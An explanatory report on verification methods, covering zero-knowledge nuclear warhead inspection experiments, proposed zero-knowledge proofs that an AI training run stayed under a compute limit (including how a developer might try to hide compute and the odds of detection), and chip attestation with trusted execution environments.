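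With a target of 1,000 bubbles, Glaser and colleagues set the pass mark so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail and be retested. At that pass mark, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 percent of the fakes. The 2014 simulations used the target of 5,000 bubbles. According to a 2015 talk by Glaser and Goldston, also titled *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, one of these simulations removed a single 543-gram segment of tungsten, 7 percent of the total.

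Philippe, Goldston and their colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, under an aluminium hood that hid the arrangement. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the cubes. The team exposed the detectors for only about four minutes at a time, because too many bubbles would hide one another in photographs. They added the counts from ten exposures to reach an effective target of 1,191 bubbles.

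The experimenters preloaded the detectors for a reference arrangement, then put five different arrangements under the hood. They scored the results with a χ² test, as in the template system on the Apple IIe. With this test and seven detectors, a genuine item should score about seven.

| Arrangement under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
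| Left and right swapped | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

In the last case, a rule that rejected everything with a chance below 1 percent would have accepted the fake. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

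The experiment also had more noise than the ideal protocol, and part of that noise could compromise secrecy. The host bases the preloads on earlier images of a genuine warhead, which are themselves noisy. If the host reused the same image for many inspections, the same errors would recur each time, and their size would depend on how many neutrons the warhead lets through. The host can make these errors as small as it likes by taking more images beforehand.

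The experiment shows that the addition works and that the result for a matching object looks like pure noise. It used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Every preload matched the reference, so the experiment did not test whether a host could pass off a fake by preparing a special preload for it.

### Telling one isotope from another

Neutrons of 14 MeV reveal shape and density well, but they interact with different isotopes of plutonium in much the same way. A host could therefore keep its weapons-grade plutonium and submit a copy made of less valuable reactor-grade plutonium. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, regard this as the main weakness of the original Princeton protocol.

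To distinguish between plutonium isotopes, Glaser and Goldston propose a second neutron beam of about 300,000 electronvolts, with detectors that form bubbles only in response to neutrons above 500,000 electronvolts. The detectors therefore miss the beam but count the faster neutrons released by fission inside the item. Neutrons at the beam's energy split plutonium-239 more readily than plutonium-240, so the count depends on the mix of isotopes. Their simulation compared two eight-centimetre plutonium spheres, a weapons-grade one with 93.7 percent plutonium-239, which produced about 1,540 bubbles per detector, and one with 81.2 percent.

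Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using a different physical effect, nuclear resonance fluorescence, in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016). In this process, a nucleus absorbs a gamma-ray photon at one of a few sharply defined energies and then emits a photon. These energies are different for every isotope.

The beam first crosses the warhead and then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes. Plutonium-239 in the warhead removes photons at the energies of plutonium-239, so fewer are left to make the plutonium-239 in the foil glow. Heavy shielding blocks the detectors' view of the warhead, and they record only the foil. For a single isotope, the brightness is roughly proportional to

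e^(−*aD*) × (1 − e^(−*bX*)),

where *D* is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, *X* is its thickness in the foil, and *a* and *b* describe how strongly it absorbs. The host keeps *X* secret, so the inspector cannot calculate *D* from the brightness. But the same foil stays in place for the reference and the test item. If the brightness changes, *D* must have changed.

Vavrek and his colleagues tested this on plates of depleted uranium, about three or six millimetres thick, between layers of plastic that stood in for explosive. In the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of the same mass per square centimetre, which an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed. They set the alarm at three standard deviations. Three measurements of two fakes with no uranium gave scores between 7.9 and 10.7. A fake with half its uranium scored 4.6. A genuine object remeasured the next day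 scored 1.7, mostly because the beam had drifted overnight.

Real warheads are much thicker. MIT News reported in 2016 that a pair of 21-second measurements could expose a fake, but that figure came from a simulation of a fairly compact Soviet warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per orientation for a thick uranium design, and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered.

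The MIT method protects less than the Princeton one, because the inspector gets a whole spectrum. One isotope produces several peaks, each with its own equation. With enough equations, the inspector might solve for *D*. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the host add plates of the same isotopes, again of unknown thickness, in front of the warhead. The inspector could then calculate only the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates.

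Slow neutrons offer another way to identify isotopes. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018), Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a system that could take its measurement in under a second. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian built a simpler version with a single detector. They timed each neutron over a flight path of about 15 metres to find its energy, and looked for the energies at which the object had absorbed neutrons. A secret filter in the beam served the same purpose as the foil.

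Molybdenum stood in for plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten. Measurements of about five minutes clearly exposed cylinders with the wrong proportions. A box with the right thickness of each metal was designed to pass when it faced the beam squarely, and it did, but it failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees. The genuine copy passed at all three angles.

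Rotation alone would not distinguish between hollow spheres with different radii but equally thick walls, because they look the same from every angle. The inspector would also have to shift the object sideways. The method works only on a bare pit, because 6.5 centimetres of explosive would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The host would first have to take the warhead apart under supervision.

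Engel and Danagoulian's filter leaves a wide range of possible pit masses, but they say they do not claim zero knowledge. With 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter, the readings would be compatible with a pit of any mass from zero to well above the amount that can sustain a chain reaction. This may be enough secrecy for many purposes, but a weapons laboratory would have to use classified information to decide. Engel and Danagoulian also suggest that preloaded, non-electronic detectors could one day turn their method into a full zero-knowledge proof.

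### Objections from Sandia

In September 2014, a panel met at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for flaws in the Princeton protocol. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) were impressed by the inspector's last-minute choice. The host normally controls the whole measurement, but this choice gives the inspector some confidence even in equipment that the host owns. They were less convinced that an honest host would reveal nothing.

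The preloads match the warhead in only one exact position. If the container is slightly to one side, every internal edge appears as a strip with too many counts next to a strip with too few. Even a shift too small to notice in one inspection could reveal an edge over many. Suppose the shift adds 25 bubbles to the 5,000 in one detector. This surplus is about a third of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from noise. Over 100 inspections with the same shift, the surplus grows to 2,500 bubbles while the standard deviation grows only to about 707, so the edge stands out at 3.5 standard deviations.

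The neutron dose must also be right. If the generator delivers only 90 percent of it, the detector with a preload of 1,800 ends up with 4,680 bubbles and the one with a preload of 4,000 ends up with 4,900, a difference that begins to reveal the warhead's image. If the generator failed to start, the inspector would see the preloads themselves.

For the same reason, the panel worried about any failed check. An inspector will want to see the equipment reject a fake at least once, to be sure that it can, but every rejection exposes some of the preload. Repeating the test is also harder than in cryptography, where the parties can deal with an occasional error by running the proof thousands of times. A warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that many more than a few tens of measurements per item would be practical.

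One response is to discard the detectors' positions. The inspector only needs to know whether all the counts are close to 5,000, so the host could shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them, turning an image into an unordered list of numbers. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had suggested this in 2013, and the Sandia panel proposed it too. The panel could not say whether an unusual spread in those numbers might still reveal secret information.

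Glaser and Goldston offered another reply based on a commitment. After the measurement, someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they show no trace of an image, the host releases them, and the inspector develops the film to check that nobody altered the detectors. In a variant, the host first examines only its own share of the detectors.

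A host that can hold back an accident can also hold back a failed fraud, and Marleau and colleagues note that this weakens the inspector's choice. A cheating host has about a 3 percent chance of passing five rounds in a row. If the treaty lets it cancel one bad round without penalty, its chance of collecting five passes rises to about 11 percent. Cancellations would therefore have to be rare, and the inspector would have to count them.

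Sandia National Laboratories later developed CONFIDANTE, a device that needs no preload. The laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* credits it to Peter Marleau, who had led the review. The two objects stand on opposite sides of a neutron detector, and a patterned mask turns around the detector. The mask is open on one side wherever it is closed on the other, so it uncovers the same part of one object that it hides of the other. If the objects are identical, the count rate stays constant. If they differ, the rate rises and falls as the mask turns.

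The device detects neutrons that the objects themselves emit, so it has no generator that could deliver the wrong dose and no stored negative that a fault could expose. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a two-dimensional version with matching and non-matching objects, and sets out procedures meant to help it gain acceptance in nuclear facilities. Sandia had measured plutonium dioxide hemispheres with an earlier prototype, so this line of work has come closer to real weapons material than the Princeton and MIT experiments. However, the objects still have to be positioned exactly. Vavrek and colleagues also pointed out in 2017 that Sandia had not shown that its passive approach could detect a neutron source built to imitate a warhead's shape and activity.

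Trusting the detectors is still a problem here, though a smaller one than with information barriers. In the procedure that Philippe, Goldston and colleagues describe, the inspector can take some of the bubble detectors home to check their calibration. After the inspection, the inspector can have others put under pressure, which turns the bubbles back into droplets, and then expose them again to see whether they still work. Both sides monitor the neutron beam with their own instruments, so the host cannot fill every detector to 5,000 bubbles and leave the beam off.

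The host worries that the inspector might tell old bubbles from new ones and so work out the preload. Glaser told Physics World in 2014 that his group still had to find out whether this was possible. Neutrons also leave a little radioactivity in the detectors, so the Princeton procedure allows the inspector to measure only the number of bubbles.

### Where does the reference warhead come from?

All these methods prove only that two objects are alike. The Sandia panel pointed out that every item a host has declared could match every other, and they could all be equivalent to an empty container. One advantage of a zero-knowledge measurement over the electronic template systems is that nobody has to store a classified spectrum between inspections. But the reference warhead itself must be present at each inspection, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has exchanged it since the last one.

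Engel and Danagoulian propose that inspectors pick the reference warhead during an unannounced visit to a missile base. Both sides then escort it to the test facility under seals with random physical patterns that a forger could not reproduce. They argue that a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes, because doing so would weaken its deterrent. This is persuasive for a large part of an arsenal, but less so for a few missiles that a host might be willing to arm with fakes if it expected inspectors to visit them.

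Marleau and colleagues suggest using the protocol itself to narrow that gap. The inspector would pick several warheads of the same type from different missiles and have the host prove that they all match. If a tenth of the missiles carried identical fakes, the chance that three random picks were all fakes would be only one in a thousand, and any mixture of real and fake would fail to match. The panel also asked, but did not answer, whether a host could prove that an item today matches the reference as it was years ago, so that nobody would have to guard the reference in between.

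Vavrek and colleagues doubt that outsiders can settle this question, since a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its warheads. The physics is more advanced than the custody arrangements it depends on. The same difficulty would arise in trying to prove what an AI model can do, where there is no reference object. But a limit on training compute concerns a number of operations, which a prover can try to prove directly.

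## Can a zero-knowledge proof show how much compute a training run used?

The evidence that a training run stayed under a compute limit consists of every multiplication and addition in the run. That is far too much for a verifier to read, and it would reveal far too much for a prover to hand over. Zero-knowledge proof systems turn a computation into equations and test those equations at a few random points.

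### Turning a computation into equations

Suppose a prover wants to show that it knows a solution of *x*³ + 2 = 29 without revealing it. The prover splits the calculation into single operations and names the intermediate results, which gives three equations, called constraints: *a* = *x* × *x*, *b* = *a* × *x*, and *b* + 2 = 29. The values *x* = 3, *a* = 9 and *b* = 27 satisfy all three constraints and together form the witness. The same method turns a neural network into trillions of constraints.

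The values are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. Arithmetic in this system, called a finite field, never rounds, which causes a problem discussed later.

Proofs about neural networks rely mostly on commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables, as Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). For large data, the commitment is often a Merkle tree. The prover hashes every entry of a table, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that one entry belongs to the table, the prover needs only that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a table of a billion entries.

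The sumcheck protocol proves that a long list of numbers has a certain sum. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7, whose sum is 17. The prover adds up each half, which gives 8 and 9, and sends the straight line 8 + *X*, which equals 8 at *X* = 0 and 9 at *X* = 1. The verifier checks that 8 + 9 = 17, picks a random number, say 4, and reads off 8 + 4 = 12. The prover blends the two halves of the list in the same proportion:

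3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1 and 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13.

The claim about four numbers is now a claim that two numbers, −1 and 13, add up to 12. After one more round, a single number remains, and the verifier checks it against the commitment. A list of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds.

If the prover claims a sum of 18, it has to send a false line, such as 8 + 2*X*. Two different lines cross in at most one point, so a verifier who picks at random from two billion numbers has at most one chance in two billion of picking that point. At any other point, the prover is left with another false claim (here 16 instead of 12), which the verifier catches in the last round. The half-sums reveal something about the list, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers.

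The protocol suits neural networks because most of their running time goes to multiplying matrices, and every entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so both sides agree on a table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

### What proofs have cost so far

Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and because the prover must account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model. The job fits on one chip only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

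The early systems proved inference. ZKML, from 2024, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In the same year, zkLLM proved one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. For a model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM takes 388 seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

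Training is harder to prove because each step adds a backward pass, which computes how every weight contributed to the error, and an update of all the weights. A run also has many steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. *zkDL* (2023) handled image networks with tens of millions of weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) took 26 to 328 seconds to prove a single training step of a small image classifier. The Kaizen system (2024) took about 15 minutes per step on the image network VGG-11.

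*VeriLoRA* (2025) proved fine-tuning steps on language models of 13 billion weights, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model itself unchanged. Each step takes two to four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by roughly 500,000. At that rate, the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B in about 67 days would need some 92,000 years to train it and produce a proof.

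That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements. The system proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion weights, while keeping the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

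In the same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved a 32-billion-weight model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, while zkLLM's take 40 to 64 times as long as Sable's per weight and token. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that a verifier could recover secret weights from about 20,000 of them.

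Nobody has shown a similar ratio for training. If proving a training run cost 50 times as much as the run itself, proving all of a $100 million run would cost about $5 billion, which is too much. Proving one step in a thousand would add only about 5 percent to the cost of the run.

### Arithmetic that depends on the order

Both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. This is tolerable for inference, since a company can serve the whole-number version to its users, but it changes the output. In Solberg's test, the two versions of one model agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. The problem is worse for training, because the proof describes a run that never took place unless the developer actually trains in whole numbers.

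AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. During training, chips usually add up products in a format called FP32, which keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216, FP32 can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 does the same. If the chip first adds the two ones together and then adds their sum to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218.

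A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they finish can vary. Two runs of the same training step on the same machine may therefore differ in their last digits. The difference doesn't matter to the developer, but it prevents the hashes from matching.

Rounding also defeats the shortcuts that make proofs affordable. To check the claim that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, a verifier working with exact numbers can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

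*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

Freivalds' test checks a claimed matrix product *AB* = *C* by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes over 5,000 times fewer multiplications than computing *AB* again. With floating-point numbers, the two results are summed in different orders and rounded differently, so an honest prover would fail an exact comparison.

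One solution is to tolerate small numerical differences. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random pieces of ordinary floating-point inference and accepts anything within a calculated rounding error, so chips can run as they normally do. But its default settings guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that threshold to one tenth increases the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073. The method does not cover training.

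Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead make the arithmetic repeatable. They choose GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, then prove the rounding along with the rest of the computation. They measured how much this slowed training for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. The slowdown was 1.6 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192.

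Most of the delay comes from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. On its own, this pass becomes 23 to 82 percent slower. Large models also often split a single matrix multiplication among the chips in one server, which the test did not include. The available repeatable methods of combining the pieces lose 64 to 89 percent of the speed of the link between those chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a purpose-built program could avoid this loss, but they have not built one.

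### Records made during the run

Their design, published in June 2026, is for pre-training dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The prover commits to a detailed record as the run proceeds and later proves only small parts of it, which the verifier picks at random.

Before training, the prover writes a training specification, a machine-readable description of one complete step. It lists the layers and their sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the way chips exchange data, and the random seeds that determine which text goes into which batch. The prover then publishes one hash:

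*h* = H( H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(starting weights) ),

where H is a hash function, R is the root of a Merkle tree and ‖ means "joined to". The specification itself stays secret. A public program, the proof checker, reads it inside the proof, and the same checker works for any model whose operations it supports.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. The prover links the hashes into a chain, so it cannot change an old entry without changing all later ones.

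A dishonest prover could still invent a complete and consistent record of a run that never happened, so the design needs outside evidence. A network tap records fingerprints of the data that passes between servers, and the prover's values must match them. A suggested substitute, weaker but available sooner, is to use programmable network cards that sign the traffic they handle.

The verifier also commits to a random seed before training by publishing a hash of it. Once the prover's record is closed and the verifier has signed it, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The prover therefore can't limit its cheating to parts it knows won't be checked, and the verifier can't choose checks to pursue a suspicion or look for secrets.

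To answer, the prover needs the weights as they were at the chosen step. The authors propose keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. But at the chip speed assumed earlier, a step of 16 million tokens takes about six seconds, so 100 steps cover only ten minutes. Keeping every version from a run of a million steps would take about 800,000 terabytes. For checks after the run, the prover would realistically have to save the weights now and then and repeat the training from the nearest saved version, which works only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. The authors count a missing answer as a failed check because a prover could otherwise hide a violation by losing the data.

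### One check, step by step

Suppose the verifier wants to check a matrix multiplication in one layer.

1. The seed selects the step, the layer and 4,605 random entries of the result.
2. The prover loads the old weights and repeats the calculation on its GPUs.
3. It passes the relevant numbers privately to the proof checker, which confirms through Merkle trees that they are the numbers committed during training.
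4. For each selected entry, the checker goes through the multiplications and additions in the declared order and confirms that every rounding is correct.
5. If the values also crossed the network, the checker compares them with the tap's fingerprints.
6. The prover sends the verifier a proof of about 200 kilobytes that the checker accepted. The verifier can check it on a laptop in milliseconds.

The checker runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that can prove it ran a public program correctly on secret inputs. The zkVM includes ready-made sets of constraints for common operations to make this fast enough. Each multiplication and its addition take about 90 constraints, which split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits and check the rounding using whole-number arithmetic. The 16-bit format used for activations has only 65,536 possible values, so a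 lookup table can cover an entire function.

The number 4,605 follows from the sampling formula. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, one random check misses them with probability 0.99, and 4,605 independent checks all miss with probability

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ *e*^(−46.3) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹,

or about 10⁻²⁰. To find the number for another target, one divides the natural logarithm of the desired odds by the fraction of wrong entries: ln(10²⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 4,605. If only 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, the verifier needs about 46,000 samples for the same certainty.

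One typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, for a batch of 2,048 tokens, has about 33.6 million results, each the sum of 16,384 products. Checking every result would take 5 × 10¹³ constraints, but checking a sample of 4,605 takes about 6.8 × 10⁹, about 7,300 times fewer. Sampling is the main reason the paper's estimate is so far below a 500,000-fold overhead.

The 10⁻²⁰ figure applies to one multiplication, not to the whole run. If 1 percent of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000 steps, it misses all the false ones with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A single false step among a million would go undetected 99.9 percent of the time. Missing one step hardly matters for a compute limit, since no one can exceed the limit by much in a single step. It would matter for a ban on certain training data, because a few steps might be enough to violate the ban.

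### The compute counter

The protocol produces a genesis proof, step proofs and an "ex-ante attestation". The genesis proof shows that the declared training procedure runs. The verifier picks random samples from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Step proofs are the random checks described above. The attestation is a promise made before the run, such as a maximum number of FLOP, and every later step proof must be consistent with it.

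For a compute limit, each step proof carries a public counter:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + cost of one step, with *F*(*t*) ≤ the promised maximum.

The cost of one step comes from the secret specification. A common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per weight per token. The forward pass multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result, which makes two operations, and the backward pass takes about four. A model with 405 billion weights and 16 million tokens per step uses

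6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step.

| Limit or total | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues) | about 26,000 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 980,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (former US reporting threshold) | about 2.6 million |

After 25,700 steps, the counter is at about 9.99 × 10²³. If the promised maximum is 10²⁴, about twenty steps later the next addition would exceed it, and the prover could no longer produce a valid proof.

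Proving the addition takes almost no computation. It is harder to show that each step was as small as declared and that there were no extra steps. Because the prover proves only a sample of the steps, the proof for step 20,000 does not by itself show that 19,999 steps came before it. That number comes from the length of the committed chain, which the tap has to confirm. The authors mention a later version that would prove every step and carry the count forward cryptographically, but they do not regard it as ready.

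### Four ways to hide compute

A prover that wants to exceed the limit has to make the run look smaller than it is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider in an appendix how it could try to do this.

A prover could train a wider model, with larger matrices than it declared. If it committed to the real weights, their Merkle tree would have the wrong shape, and opening a single weight would reveal the difference. But the prover could instead commit to a small dummy model and train a large one on the same machines, and then only the network traffic would reveal the large model.

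If the model had more layers than declared, the hashes would end at the last declared layer, but the values there would not produce the final output. The corrections passed back from the output would not match either. The servers would also exchange more data than a model of the declared depth requires.

The prover could also use more data than it committed to. If it uses α times as much, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps contain text that is missing from the committed dataset. With *Q* random checks of the inputs, the verifier's chance of noticing is

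1 − α^(−*Q*).

The prover from the first section declared 8 × 10²³ FLOP but used 3 × 10²⁴. If all the excess came from extra data, α would be 3.75, and four checks would expose it with 99.5 percent probability. Exposing an excess of only 10 percent with 99 percent probability would take 49 checks.

The last option is to run more steps than declared. Detecting this needs no cryptography. Servers that train a model together exchange data at every step, so the tap can count the steps, and the verifier compares the count with the length of the chain.

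The authors estimate that the checks for a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 random proofs of full steps. The low figure depends heavily on the network tap, because nothing else exposes extra steps or a dummy model. The tap does not capture data that chips exchange inside one server. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gap is not very dangerous by itself, because a server with eight H100s would need about ten years to reach the limit. A hidden run on many servers would have to use the network. If those servers were in another building, finding them would depend on full accounting.

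### Measurements and estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have published a blueprint and some benchmarks, but not a working system. They estimate, based only partly on measurements, that verification would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and 8 chips |
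| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program; an earlier version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | about 90 | Estimated; could be 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumed from general benchmarks; perhaps optimistic |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from the estimates above |
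| Mixed programme of about 10,600 checks | about $326,000 | Calculated from the estimates above |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months | Forecast |

The estimated price of a full-step proof is probably too low. It assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but a step of 16 million tokens contains about 8,000 such batches. The chips compute the change to a weight by adding up contributions from every token, so each sampled entry would be a sum of 16 million products instead of 2,048. At 90 constraints per product, a proof of the whole step would cost about $3 million. A verifier could avoid this cost by also picking one of the 8,000 batches at random, but then the proof would not cover a full step, and the odds of missing a violation would have to account for the random choice of batch.

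Even with this correction, using the design to check a compute limit would take little extra computation, because it does not need many full-step proofs. The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic is less certain, because nobody has measured it on thousands of chips with the mix of techniques that developers use for their largest models.

### What is still missing

The authors list thirteen open problems and consider a proof of the backward pass the riskiest. Their target is a proof for a language model with a million weights, tiny by current standards, that matches the GPU's results to the last digit. They know of no such proof. zkDL and Kaizen proved backward passes through larger image networks, but in whole numbers, so a backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic of real training remains unproved. The authors say they would have to redesign the protocol if such a proof turned out to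 be impossible.

Matching the network recordings to the model is also difficult. The software that moves data between Nvidia chips splits and combines it in ways that depend on its settings, and Nvidia does not guarantee a stable format. Until somebody establishes one, perhaps by modifying the software, the tap's fingerprints can't be used to check the prover's values.

Hardware errors will also cause false alarms. Chips corrupt a number without reporting it about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation. A run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and a cheating prover could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them. The authors don't yet have a test that distinguishes the two.

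The most serious gap is in the kinds of training covered. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The specification cannot fix in advance which parts each token will use, so the prover would have to commit to every choice and prove it. This looks solvable, since FlashProve and Sable already prove such choices for inference. The compute counter would also have to count only the weights each token uses.

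Proofs for reinforcement learning are further off. The model generates answers, receives a score for each and learns from the results, so most of its training data does not exist when the run begins. The prover would have to commit to the random seeds and prove how the model produced the answers and how the scores were calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can score the answers. A treaty that relied on the present design would not cover a growing share of the compute in frontier training.

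Newer work has not filled these gaps. The November review by Xia and colleagues lists no system that proves the full pre-training of a language model. It does list VFT, which proves fine-tuning steps in 17 to 31 seconds each and can combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole fine-tuning run. *zkLLMPoT* avoids the backward pass. The prover commits to a finished model, the verifier then chooses test texts, and the prover shows how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. But a good score does not show how much compute went into the model, because an efficient developer could reach it with far fewer operations than a wasteful one.

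Another approach takes less computation but gives up zero knowledge. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeat randomly chosen steps to check them. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. However, their verifier has access to the model's complete starting state, and their prototype relies on a scrambled program on the trainer's machine that the trainer is supposed to be unable to alter. This may be enough for scientists who want to trust each other's results, but it is hardly enough for rival states.

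Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose cryptography partly to avoid special chips. Those chips come from a handful of companies, and the researchers expect that developing them for this purpose would take six to ten years. But to see the traffic inside a server, the researchers look to protected execution on the GPU itself, which would again require trusting the chip and its maker.

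## Can AI chips attest to what they ran?

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation because they have to work even if the verifier trusts nothing about the machine that did the work. If both sides trusted the chip, it could record which program it had loaded and sign the record, and the verifier would only have to check the signature and read the program. This signed record is called an attestation. It comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region of a chip that shields code and data from whoever operates the machine.

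### From start-up to signed report

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how chips use such keys:

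1. In the factory, the chip's maker burns a unique private key into the chip and issues a certificate for it. This key vouches for a second one, the attestation key, which signs the reports.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The combined hash is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts this number, the measurement and its firmware versions into a report and signs it. The random number prevents the prover from sending an old report again.
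4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the maker's own root key.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the hash of software it has already reviewed.

Each piece of software extends the measurement of the pieces before it:

*m*ᵢ = H( *m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*s*ᵢ) ),

where *s*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of software. A malicious program cannot hide by resetting the measurement, because the chip has hashed it before it starts to run, and later software can only add to the chain.

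The last step also requires linking the hash to the source code that the verifier has read. The best link is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that most software is not yet built this way and developers often rely on a trusted build service instead.

### What companies already use

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor can read only in encrypted form. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Tencent rent out these confidential machines.

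Large AI models need GPUs as well. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own built-in key, start-up measurement and signed report. It also encrypts data traveling between the GPU and the CPU. A customer can have both chips checked together. Intel says its attestation service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to a similar service at Nvidia.

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil run AI services of this kind. The user's app checks the attestation, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so the company running the service should be unable to read the conversation. The same technology can protect a model on someone else's servers. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers such a case and makes the model's provider and the owner of the confidential platform responsible for the software image. They must register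 the image's hash before anyone releases the keys for real use.

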